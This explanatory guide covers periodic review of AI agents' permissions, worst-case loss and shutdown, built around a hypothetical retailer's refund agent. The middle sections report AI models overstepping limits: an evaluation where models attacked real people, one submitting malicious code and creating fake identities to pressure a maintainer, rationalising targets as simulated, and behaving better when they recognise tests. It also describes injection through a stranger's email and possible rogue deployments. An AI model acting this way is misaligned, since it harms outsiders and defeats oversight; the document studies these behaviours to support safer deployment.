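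If the retailer's payment system pays a refund but its reply gets lost, the agent might assume the refund failed and issue it again. This costs at most $200 for one customer, but during an outage it could affect every refund. The remedy is for the payment system to reject a second refund on the same order.

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, used FMEA to compile the *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the team had to add seven categories after a year of tests. One covers an attacker who plants information early in a session to bias what the agent does later. Microsoft suggests asking whether each category could occur in one's own system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. That is a useful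 way to begin a list, but seven additions in a year suggest that no published list will be complete.

The company's own processes may also fail. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists unclear escalation paths and weak change control among the causes of failure. These rarely start an incident, but they can lengthen the response from five minutes to four hours.

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used FMEA for a different purpose, to decide which warnings people should read. They ran an early-stage auditing system 220 times on synthetic documents. Their rules sent 10,210 marginal findings to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people. However, the monitors could not tell runs with planted errors from runs without them, because larger defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference. Ranking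 findings by severity greatly reduces how much people have to read, but it does not help with problems the monitors miss.

FMEA also tends to miss harm that occurs when every component works. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, looks for inadequate control instead of broken parts. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes STPA as a worst-case method with five steps, which apply to the retailer as follows.

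1. Define the losses to prevent, such as losing the production data.
2. Draw who or what controls what, and what feedback comes back. The refund agent can direct the maintenance agent through the queue, and nobody checks the tasks.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. The refund agent might add a deletion task because a stranger's email asked for one.
4. Work out why that could happen. The queue might not record where a request came from.
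5. Write a requirement that prevents it. The queue must refuse deletion tasks from the refund agent.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, applied STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In the example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. There is no attacker, and each tool works as intended. Doshi and colleagues begin with the people affected and what they value, such as privacy, and treat the opposite of each value as a possible loss. They then turn the resulting requirements into rules that separate software applies to every tool call. The software blocks some calls, requires some, allows some, and asks the user about doubtful ones.

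In a formal model of the system without the rules, a checking program quickly found ways for private data to leak into an email. With the rules added, it found none among all sequences up to a fixed length. This guarantee covers only the model, not a working product, and it depends on somebody labelling private data correctly.

STPA can also cover model upgrades. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) counts any mismatch between the safeguards and the deployed model's actual capability or autonomy as a hazard. The system must then detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Anthropic's agent had such a mismatch in November 2025, at least with respect to its written estimate.

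### Financial models

Hazard analysis finds harms, while financial models try to put a price on them. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would lose and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to agents:

expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius.

If each step of a task has a chance h of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful step in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at 0.01%, this gives 1.0% for 100 steps and 2.0% for 200. Severity is the size of the harm times the share that nobody reverses. If the company notices in time in 80% of cases and can repair the damage in half of those, it reverses 40% and 60% remains. Harm from emailing customer records can't be reversed, so all of it remains. Blast radius is the number of records, accounts or dollars the agent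 can reach, including through permissions it has never used but an attacker might.

Multiplying average values can badly underestimate the result, because an attack can make all three factors worse at once. Suppose that in 97 weeks out of 100 the refund agent has a 0.1% chance of running out of control, and somebody stops it after it loses $60,000. In the other three weeks an attacker raises the chance to 20% and silences the alert, so the loss reaches $2.88 million. The expected loss is about $17,300 a week, but multiplying the average chance (0.7%) by the average loss ($144,600) gives only about $1,000. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, multiplying averages understated the result by only a factor of 2.1. Attacks occurred in just 3% of all episodes but caused 98% of the worst 1%. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration, and call estimating real ones the central open problem.

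Banks also hold capital against losses far above the average. A similar reserve works for refunds, but Nagaraj and Lee argue that irreversible harm can only be prevented, because customer data, for example, can't be recalled once it has been sent.

To price insurance for an agent, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) convert its log into an expected claim in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. They score each action and multiply the score by how irreversible the action is, so an action that only reads data scores zero. They then estimate the probability and size of a claim from these scores, the customer's assets and the contract terms, and charge extra for the worst 5% of outcomes. On 1,000 real logs from coding agents, stopping or reviewing risky actions reduced the average loss in that worst 5% by 72%.

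Xu and colleagues assigned those losses using written rules, not insurance payouts, because claims records for agents don't yet exist. Expert auditors accepted 295 of 300 assigned values, which supports the rules but doesn't replace claims data. The paper's scores predicted failure only modestly well, at 0.637, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Its conclusion that an agent can be priced only if it has a defined role and bounded permissions is more useful to a reviewer.

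Two proposals would turn the estimate into a limit. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) would price each refund, payment or database change before it runs and allow it only if a remaining reserve covers the price. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines an agent's maximum blast radius as the resources within its scope whose assigned harm fits its remaining budget, and proves that a sub-agent's maximum can never exceed its parent's. The retailer's daily cap is a simple version of both. The budget is obvious when the harm is financial, but otherwise somebody has to decide how much harm each resource represents, and the proof's usefulness depends on how accurate those values are.

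### Why limits should follow access

Clinton concludes from the November incident that companies should limit what agents can access and do, rather than base their designs on what they believe the current model can't do.

1. **A limit has to hold for as long as the agent runs.** This includes unusual inputs and later models.
2. **An agent can't cause more harm than its reach allows.** This holds whatever the model intends or understands.
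3. **What a model does within its reach can change while its permissions stay the same.** Anthropic's agent changed after an upgrade, and Summer Yue's changed when it lost an instruction.
4. **Beliefs about ability come from what a model has done so far.** Behavioural tests can improve those beliefs, but a model may still do something new.

A company should set an agent's permissions so that the company could bear the worst loss the agent could credibly cause with them.

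The second premise is the weakest. It is true by definition if the reviewer knows the agent's whole reach, but reach can depend on ability. A locked system is within reach of a model that can break into it, as Anthropic's models showed when they got into real companies' systems during tests. A persuasive model might also get access by asking an employee for it. The reviewer should therefore consider ability, but only to raise the estimate of harm. Evidence that a model is good at breaking into systems should add those systems to its reach, but a belief that it isn't clever enough to misuse a permission should never justify granting one.

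Access can also be too limited. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a company's account of a year of using agents, in which overly narrow permissions left them reasoning from incomplete information. Its solution is to separate read access from write access. The agent reads widely to prepare a proposal, and a different account with narrow write permission carries it out once somebody has approved it. This suits a maintenance agent better than the refund agent, because much of the danger from the refund agent comes from what it can read.

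### Whether the worst case is always a catastrophe

A sceptic might say that the worst case for any agent is a disaster, so calculating it can't guide a decision. Schneier (2010) makes a broader version of this complaint about security policy in *Worst-Case Thinking*, arguing that such thinking leaves out probability and benefit, and requires anyone who proposes something to prove that a disaster is impossible. It can also justify any position, because refusing to act could lead to disaster too. For example, a nuclear power station could melt down, but without one the country could run short of electricity.

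This criticism is fair for the worst conceivable outcome, which depends on imagination. The worst credible loss varies widely between agents and designs. For the refund agent's payments, it is $20,000, $60,000 or $2.88 million, depending on the safeguards. For Anthropic's incident-response agent, it was originally a few log lines. Auditors can use these estimates to decide which agent to review first and which safeguard to buy.

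Applying the same calculation to the alternative, a human clerk, addresses Schneier's point about refusing to act. A dishonest clerk who entered a $200 refund every thirty seconds for four hours could pay out $96,000. The refund agent is more dangerous than that clerk without a daily cap, but less dangerous with it.

For some agents, such as one with an administrator's credentials and an unrestricted command line, the worst credible loss is everything the company has. The estimate is still useful in these cases, because the company learns that no limit outside the agent is protecting it.

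Schneier is right that a worst case alone can't settle whether to use an agent. The retailer still has to weigh how likely a runaway is and how much quick refunds are worth to it. But it may be able to accept the risk of losing $20,000 without knowing how likely that loss is. To accept the risk of losing $2.88 million, it would need a good estimate of the probability, which nobody can yet measure well.

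## Testing whether an agent could and would cause the harm

The refund agent's permissions allow a loss of $2.88 million, but they don't show how likely that loss is. For an agent to cause harm within its reach, the model must be able to carry out the harmful actions, have some tendency to take them, and be in circumstances that let it succeed.

Suppose a stranger's email asks the refund agent to have the production database deleted. For that to happen, the agent has to be able to write a task that the maintenance agent will understand, which any current model can do. It also has to act on the request instead of ignoring it, and the queue has to accept the task. An agent's "tendency" to cause harm includes following hidden instructions, misreading an outage and taking unauthorised shortcuts, so it doesn't require malice.

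### Four ways to test an agent

Testers measure ability with capability tasks, which have a definite goal and a way to check whether the model reached it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers capture-the-flag challenges and simulated multi-step attacks. Success shows that a model has the ability under the test conditions, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with better tools, more time or its safety filters switched off.

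Capability tasks don't show what a model will do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that alignment tests have to establish whether models will misbehave when they have the chance. One method, used in Zhang and colleagues' study, is to put the model in a simulated workplace where a harmful option is available. In many such tests, a second AI model simulates the outside world. If the refund agent asks for a customer's order, the second model invents a plausible record. The agent can't do any real damage, but an invented record may contain details that reveal the simulation.

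Testers can also rerun a real incident from a chosen moment, change one detail and see whether the agent acts differently. This is the best way to find out why an agent did something, but it starts from a situation that has already gone wrong, which can greatly affect the result. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview did not begin sabotage on its own, but when testers placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued at twice the rate of earlier models.

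The retailer also needs to run a supervised exercise on a copy of its live systems, with invented customers and fake money, because none of these tests shows whether its own safeguards work. Staff can then check whether the payment system stops at $20,000 and whether the queue blocks a deletion.

### METR's assessment of four AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* applies the same three-part reasoning to the agents that AI companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing.

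METR also used its own tests of these models and public ones, published research, and the results of a red-teaming exercise inside Anthropic. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public details could appear in the public version. METR assessed companies rather than individual models so it could repeat the assessments periodically instead of waiting for a product launch.

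The report divides the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It applies these to "rogue deployments", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

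METR was unusually open about the limits on its independence. The companies could not veto the public report, which METR describes as an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have withdrawn silently before it approved the use of its information, and each could redact whatever it wanted. METR explicitly noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

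METR also depends on good relations with these companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The most serious of these limits seems to be that a company could withdraw without readers knowing, because a company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to do so. The redactions matter less to the main conclusion, which was already uncomfortable for the companies that stayed.

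METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. It doesn't seem to have published one by early December, so its conclusion still describes the models of February and March.

### UK AISI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, a test of what AI models could do also became an unplanned test of what they tend to do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. UK AISI tested seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

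In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

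In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software to reach its users. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. Mythos 5 had shown the tendency and much of the ability to cause harm, so the outcome depended on how carefully the maintainer reviewed the code.

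The circumstances partly explain what the agents did. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted limits. But some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. UK AISI had not forbidden the agents to use the internet in this way or to deceive people, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

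The 21% figure would be a poor estimate for any other setting. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The task was also to break into something, whereas the refund agent's task is to answer customers.

### Replaying the attack with different facts

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reran the worst case at UK AISI to find out what would have stopped the model. They took the transcript from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, compacted it into a summary as the original test had done, and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the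 test, or that the internet was real.

The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access generated fictional results for the model's tool calls. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would hurt someone. But when it resumed work, it continued to prepare or carry out the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

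Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their conduct was clear in just three models.

This is a strong reason not to test an agent by interviewing it. The refund agent would probably answer that it must not export 200,000 customer records to investigate a faulty lamp. That answer would be weak evidence of what it would do halfway through the investigation, when lookups are slow and complaints are queuing.

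The justifications Mythos 5 gave were often poor. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent placed there for the exercise because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the clearly invalid justifications always supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured finishing the task, but they could not confirm this without access to the training process.

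Anthropic ran similar experiments on its own incidents. One tested how the model responded to evidence about two facts that a reviewer might easily confuse: whether the target was real and whether access was permitted. In reruns of an incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, the model engaged with the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding a public record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of that was only reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so only evidence about its authority to access the systems changed its behavior.

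Mythos 5 responded differently. In the incident where it published a malicious package, Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. A written prohibition may therefore work better on some models than on others.

A model can also look safe in reruns of one incident and dangerous in reruns of another. Anthropic replayed single turns from three incidents with newer models. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every rerun of the Mythos 5 incident, but in almost none of the reruns of the incident involving an internal research model. In both cases it was continuing another model's work, so neither result shows how often Opus 5 would have got into that position by itself.

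### Rates in new scenarios

To see how models behave from a fresh start, testers need many scenarios that aren't copied from a single transcript. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated security challenges. Each named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main obstacle given in its written reasoning when it did not.

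| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

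Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a rate of 0% in the table, but Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it would not work. If GPT-5.5's reasoning is a fair guide, a more capable model with the same tendency would have attacked. The rates for OpenAI's successive models are consistent with this, rising from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The 8% rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

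Anthropic built its own version of UK AISI's test, in which the agent could solve the challenge only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the worst and both newer models much better, but the size of the improvement differed greatly between the tests. Opus 5's rate was about thirty times as high in Anthropic's test as in UK AISI's.

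The two tests counted somewhat different actions, and a challenge with no permitted solution puts more pressure on a model. Either difference could explain much of the gap. But a company that saw only one test would have concluded that Opus 5 almost never does this or that it does so nearly a third of the time, depending on the test. These tests are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a model will cause harm.

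### From a simulation to live use

Simulated tests can overstate the danger if a model realises its surroundings are fake and attacks because it thinks nobody can be hurt. They can also understate the danger if the model realises somebody is testing its conduct and behaves better than usual.

Both problems affect the results in the table. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result may be higher than it would be in real conditions. In Anthropic's test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

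An agent that recognizes an alignment test raises the opposite doubt, since it may behave better because it is being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, although it identified the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. The later Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect such a test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of the test.

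A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share g of runs and always behaves well when it does. If the overall rate of harmful action is o, the rate in the remaining runs is

r = o / (1 − g).

If a model misbehaves in 1% of all test runs, but recognises 90% of the runs as tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in 10% of the others. If a model never misbehaves in 300 runs, the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour would normally be about 1%, with 95% confidence. But if it recognised all but 30 of those runs as tests, the limit for ordinary conditions is about 10%. This calculation assumes that the scenarios a model recognises are as tempting as the rest, which nobody has established.

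Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful conduct in a test as important evidence even if the model has described the test as simulated. That seems right, since an agent that acts safely only when it correctly identifies what is real will sometimes mistake a real situation for a simulated one. Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation while attacking real people. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of its internal traffic from real work showed signs of such beliefs.

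Most of this evidence comes from security challenges with the usual filters switched off. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply outside security work. A retailer therefore can't treat the 60% or the 80% as the chance that its refund agent will go wrong. The findings do show that a capable model under pressure to finish may act against its instructions, and Zhang and colleagues found milder cases of this in everyday tasks.

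### How a developer's risk report uses the evidence

Some developers publish risk reports that use this kind of evidence to argue that the danger from their models is acceptably low. They usually begin by listing ways the model could cause a disaster. For each one, the developer tries to show that the model lacks the ability or the tendency to cause it, or that circumstances would stop it. The developer then judges how much risk remains.

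Anthropic concluded in its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not completely negligible. It was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. Anthropic did not consider either claim sufficient by itself, so it also examined the main routes to harm individually.

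METR reviewed the pilot and saw more than the public did. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of an internal team's critique, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. This is much better than reviewing only the published text, though Anthropic still chose which internal documents to hand over.

As models improve, developers can rely less on arguing that an agent is unable to cause the harm. They then have to rely more on safeguards and on evidence that the agent would not tend to cause it, which comes largely from simulated tests. In September 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as that in its incidents. In particular, it had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

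Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the current example of its kind, predates that assessment. A customer who relies on it should find out which of its claims about what the model tends to do depend on the earlier tests, and whether Anthropic has since revised those claims. The customer should also check that the report covers the model version in use. No report from Anthropic could cover the third condition for the retailer, because Anthropic doesn't know what the retailer's task queue accepts.

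### What a company can test for itself

A company without research staff can't examine a model's internal activity or study its training, and the supplier may not provide the model's full written reasoning. The company can still run its own agent on its own tasks and record what the agent does. Testers can use the public version of Petri, the simulation tool used in both organisations' experiments, although Anthropic's internal version has more elaborate features. For the refund agent, a copy of the retailer's systems filled with invented customers would probably be more convincing than a simulation, and the retailer needs such a copy anyway to test its spending cap.

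The copy must not be able to reach real systems or people. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that escapes, accidental connections and deliberate internet access have all let recent tests reach outsiders. The retailer should use fake credentials, direct all email to a mailbox it owns, and check that the test machine can't reach an outside website before the agent starts. Someone should watch each session and be able to cut the agent off.

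The August export is a good first test. The retailer can restore the situation just before it, with several complaints about one lamp, and run the agent 20 times. The retailer can then repeat the runs with a single change, such as an instruction to open only the records of customers who have written in. If the exports stop, the instruction helps, at least with that model. If they continue in even two or three runs, the retailer must remove the permission.

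The retailer should also include a task that the agent can't properly finish, as Anthropic now does. For example, a customer could send three increasingly angry emails demanding the $300 refund that exceeds the agent's limit. The agent should pass the case to a person. If it instead splits the refund in two to stay under its limit, it shows the same fault, on a small scale, as a model that attacks an outsider because it can't reach its real target.

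Small tests can reveal large differences between models. If an old model oversteps in 16 of 20 runs and its replacement in 6 of 20, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Distinguishing a rate of 3% from one of 1% would take about 800 runs of each model. Few companies will do that many for a refund agent, and those that did would have to vary the emails enough that the runs didn't just repeat the same few situations.

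A clean test result also doesn't rule out substantial harm. Even if 300 realistic test requests produce no bad refunds, the true rate could still be about 1%. At 20,000 refunds a quarter, that would mean 200 bad refunds, worth up to $40,000. The retailer can narrow the agent's permissions in response to a bad result, but it should not raise the daily cap because of a good one.

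## The review: when it happens, what it asks and who conducts it

A periodic review forces someone with the power to change the refund agent to decide what to do about the retailer's findings. Until someone makes that decision, the findings can't protect the business.

### From the evidence pack to sign-off

The security team should assemble the evidence about a week before the meeting, taking it directly from the systems. If the agent's owner did this, the owner would choose which logs and settings everyone else saw. The pack should contain:

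- the owner's statement of what the agent is for, what it may do and what it must not do
- the permissions inventory, with each permission's use and every change since the last review
- a map of the agents and systems it can influence
- the results of the log search, including which records the search left out
- the list of unsupervised actions
- the worst credible loss and the safeguards it assumes
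- the latest shutdown drill and behavioural tests
- the last review's decisions, with proof that somebody carried them out

At the retailer, four people need to attend the review. The head of customer service owns the agent and knows what the job requires. A security reviewer runs the meeting. The database manager looks after the system that the agent could damage most. The finance director attends because, as Clinton says, only people with the authority to accept a risk should do so, and a head of customer service can't accept a loss of $2.88 million on the company's behalf.

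The meeting should start with the last review's decisions, since unfinished changes may affect everything else. The group then goes through the permissions, removing each one unless its owner gives a current reason to keep it. Someone who signs off on forty permissions in a few minutes may be reading them as carelessly as people read permission requests. The security team can test this by adding an invented permission to the list but not to the system. If nobody questions it, the other signatures are weak evidence that anyone checked those permissions.

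Clinton advises reviewers to look for conditions under which they would approve an agent, rather than simply approving or rejecting it. A review can then end in one of five decisions. The deadlines in the table are a reasonable starting point.

| Decision | When it fits | What has to happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Every answer is acceptable | Record the reason and the date of the next review | The same day |
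| Narrow | The job needs less than the permission allows | Remove an operation, or limit its amounts or data | One week, or at once after misuse |
| Add approval | The job needs the permission, but one action could do serious harm | Have a person examine each such action first | Before the agent next uses the permission |
| Suspend | An answer is unacceptable, or nobody has the evidence | Stop the agent, withdraw its credentials and give its work to people | During the meeting |
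| Retire | Nobody needs the agent, or nobody will own it | Delete its accounts and keys, cancel its queued tasks and keep its logs | Suspend at once, delete within a month |

The finance director then signs a page that states the decisions, the worst credible loss the company is accepting and the safeguards that figure depends on.

After a permission has been reported as removed, somebody other than the person who made the change should try the operation with the agent's credentials, for instance by exporting a single dummy record, and keep the refusal as evidence. This test is needed because a ticket marked "done" doesn't prove that the agent has lost the permission.

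Even this test can mislead if the system checks permissions only at startup. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's national cyber agency (ASD's ACSC) and five others from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that an attacker can exploit outdated approvals in such systems. The retailer should therefore repeat the test in a session that began before the change. A week later, it should also check that nobody has restored the permission to get a failing job working, and that the agent hasn't found another way to do the same thing.

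### The questions

Published question lists are useful but leave gaps. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* has seven questions about the agent's identity and access, its records, human control, the model's built-in safety, limits in the agent's tools, screening of inputs and outputs, and testing against prompt injection. A company could answer yes to all seven without knowing how much money the agent could lose or how to switch it off. Goli does ask whether the company can stop the agent, and wants a tested procedure that halts it, revokes its credentials and cancels its queued actions.

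The table below covers every subject in the review. If the review produces an answer listed in the last column, the agent should be stopped until somebody fixes the problem.

| Subject | Question | Evidence | Answer that should stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | What is the agent for, and who answers for it? | The owner's signed statement of its authority | Nobody can name a current purpose or owner |
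| Permissions | Does the job still need each permission, at this scope? | The inventory, compared with the logs and the owner's statement | It has used a permission without authority and still holds it |
| Reach | What can it cause through other agents and systems? | A map of who can write to and read each shared resource | A stranger's text can lead to irreversible damage with no check on the way |
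| Records | Can a reviewer reconstruct an action from months ago? | The full record of one action that the reviewer picks | The record is missing, or the agent could have altered it |
| Supervision | Which actions take effect before anyone examines them? | For each action, what the approver sees and how long they have | An action that requires approval has gone ahead without it |
| Worst credible loss | How much harm could it do if the alerts failed? | The calculation, with every safeguard it assumes | More than the company could bear, or nobody knows |
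| Shutdown | Can staff stop it at any hour, along with its queued work? | A timed drill, including one at night | Staff can't stop it, or its work carries on afterwards |

The company should also know how much a shutdown would switch off, because staff may hesitate to use the only switch at 3 a.m. if it also stops every other agent in the company. Clinton recommends preparing three levels of shutdown: disabling all connections for everyone, withdrawing access from particular groups, and blocking only the write operations on one connection.

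Here are five of the refund agent's answers.

| Subject | What the retailer finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | It still settles small claims, and the head of customer service owns it | Keep |
| Permissions | It used 7 of its 12 permissions, and exported every customer record without authority | Remove the export during the meeting and the five unused permissions within a week. Restore the year-end list in December |
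| Reach | A stranger's email could lead to deletions in the production database | Withdraw its permission to add tasks until the queue refuses deletions |
| Worst credible loss | $2.88 million if the alert fails | Have a clerk approve every refund until the payment system enforces a daily cap of $20,000 |
| Shutdown | Staff stopped it in four minutes on a weekday afternoon, but nobody has tried at night | Run the drill at 3 a.m. within two weeks |

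Each of the answers on permissions, reach and loss is reason enough to stop the agent. The retailer can avoid a long suspension because it can remove the export and the queue permission in minutes. The payment provider might need two days to set the cap. Until then, a clerk would approve the refunds. At about 220 refunds a day and 33 seconds each, this would take two hours a day, which is tolerable for two days.

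### How often to hold a review

In its 2026 guidance for agents, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends that software analyse every agent's permissions each day. Once a week, the security team should work through the findings in order of severity and turn them into requests for changes. People should also hold a formal review, at an interval that depends on the agent's risk, and record their findings, changes and sign-off. An alert should go out immediately whenever somebody changes an agent's permissions.

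AWS does not set an interval in days for the formal review, but it warns against relying on yearly reviews. It also warns against using one interval for every agent, because an agent that can change production data would then get no more scrutiny than one that only provides information. AWS recommends combining software with people because automated findings achieve nothing if nobody acts on them, and people working without software check too rarely. AWS sells the tools it recommends for the daily analysis, but this reasoning applies to any supplier's tools.

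Daily analysis is also slow to catch permissions that an agent no longer needs. If the software flags a permission after 90 days without use, the flag comes 90 days late however often the software runs. An owner who knows that the shop has stopped offering store credit can say so at the next review meeting. If a permission becomes unnecessary at a random time, the average wait for the next review is half the interval between reviews, or about 46 days with quarterly reviews, 91 with six-monthly ones and 183 with yearly ones. Removing the permission then takes additional time.

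The main security standards give companies a lot of freedom over these intervals. NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53, lets each organisation set them for both people's accounts and service accounts. Release 5.2.0, finalised in August 2025, left the catalogue's recommended sets of controls unchanged. Some national versions are stricter. A profile in the Canadian equivalent, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, requires a review at least monthly, but allows reviewers to check only what has changed since the last one.

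NIST is also working on guidance that would adapt the catalogue to agents. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases. (The title follows a September executive order that told US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment card data, has different review rules for people's accounts and programs' accounts. It requires companies to review people's accounts at least every six months, a rule Microsoft reproduces in its compliance guide. For programs' accounts, each company sets the interval itself through a written risk analysis. The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which publishes the standard, suggests at least every six months for these too in *PCI DSS v4.x* (2023). Version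 4.0.1 was still the version open for comment in June and July 2026, according to notices listed alongside Malone's *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (2026).

| Standard | People's accounts | Programs' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, release 5.2.0 | The organisation chooses | The organisation chooses |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | At least every six months | The organisation chooses through a risk analysis, with six months as the suggested maximum |

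The more flexible rule for programs is a poor fit for agents, because an agent's code doesn't determine how the agent uses its access. Companies shouldn't default to the suggested six months for agents.

The risk analysis that PCI DSS requires is a better guide than the suggested interval. The company names what it is protecting and what could go wrong, then lists whatever makes harm more likely or more serious, such as exposure to untrusted networks or large amounts of sensitive data. It must use this analysis to justify the interval, even if it chooses the suggested one, and revisit the analysis every year and after any change that could affect the risk. Six months would be hard to justify for the refund agent, which reads strangers' emails, can open 200,000 customer records and pays out money.

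A full review every quarter seems about right for both of the retailer's agents, with monthly reviews for the first three months after either is introduced. An agent that only summarises public documents might need one review a year. When a company gives an agent to a small group first and expands access later, as Anthropic does, each expansion is a good time for another review.

### Events that should trigger an early review

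If reviews happen only on a fixed schedule, an agent that changes the day after one won't be reviewed again until the next. Some events should therefore prompt a review of the affected questions within days.

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The agent gets a new model, or a new version of its model | Behavioural tests, and how it uses its permissions |
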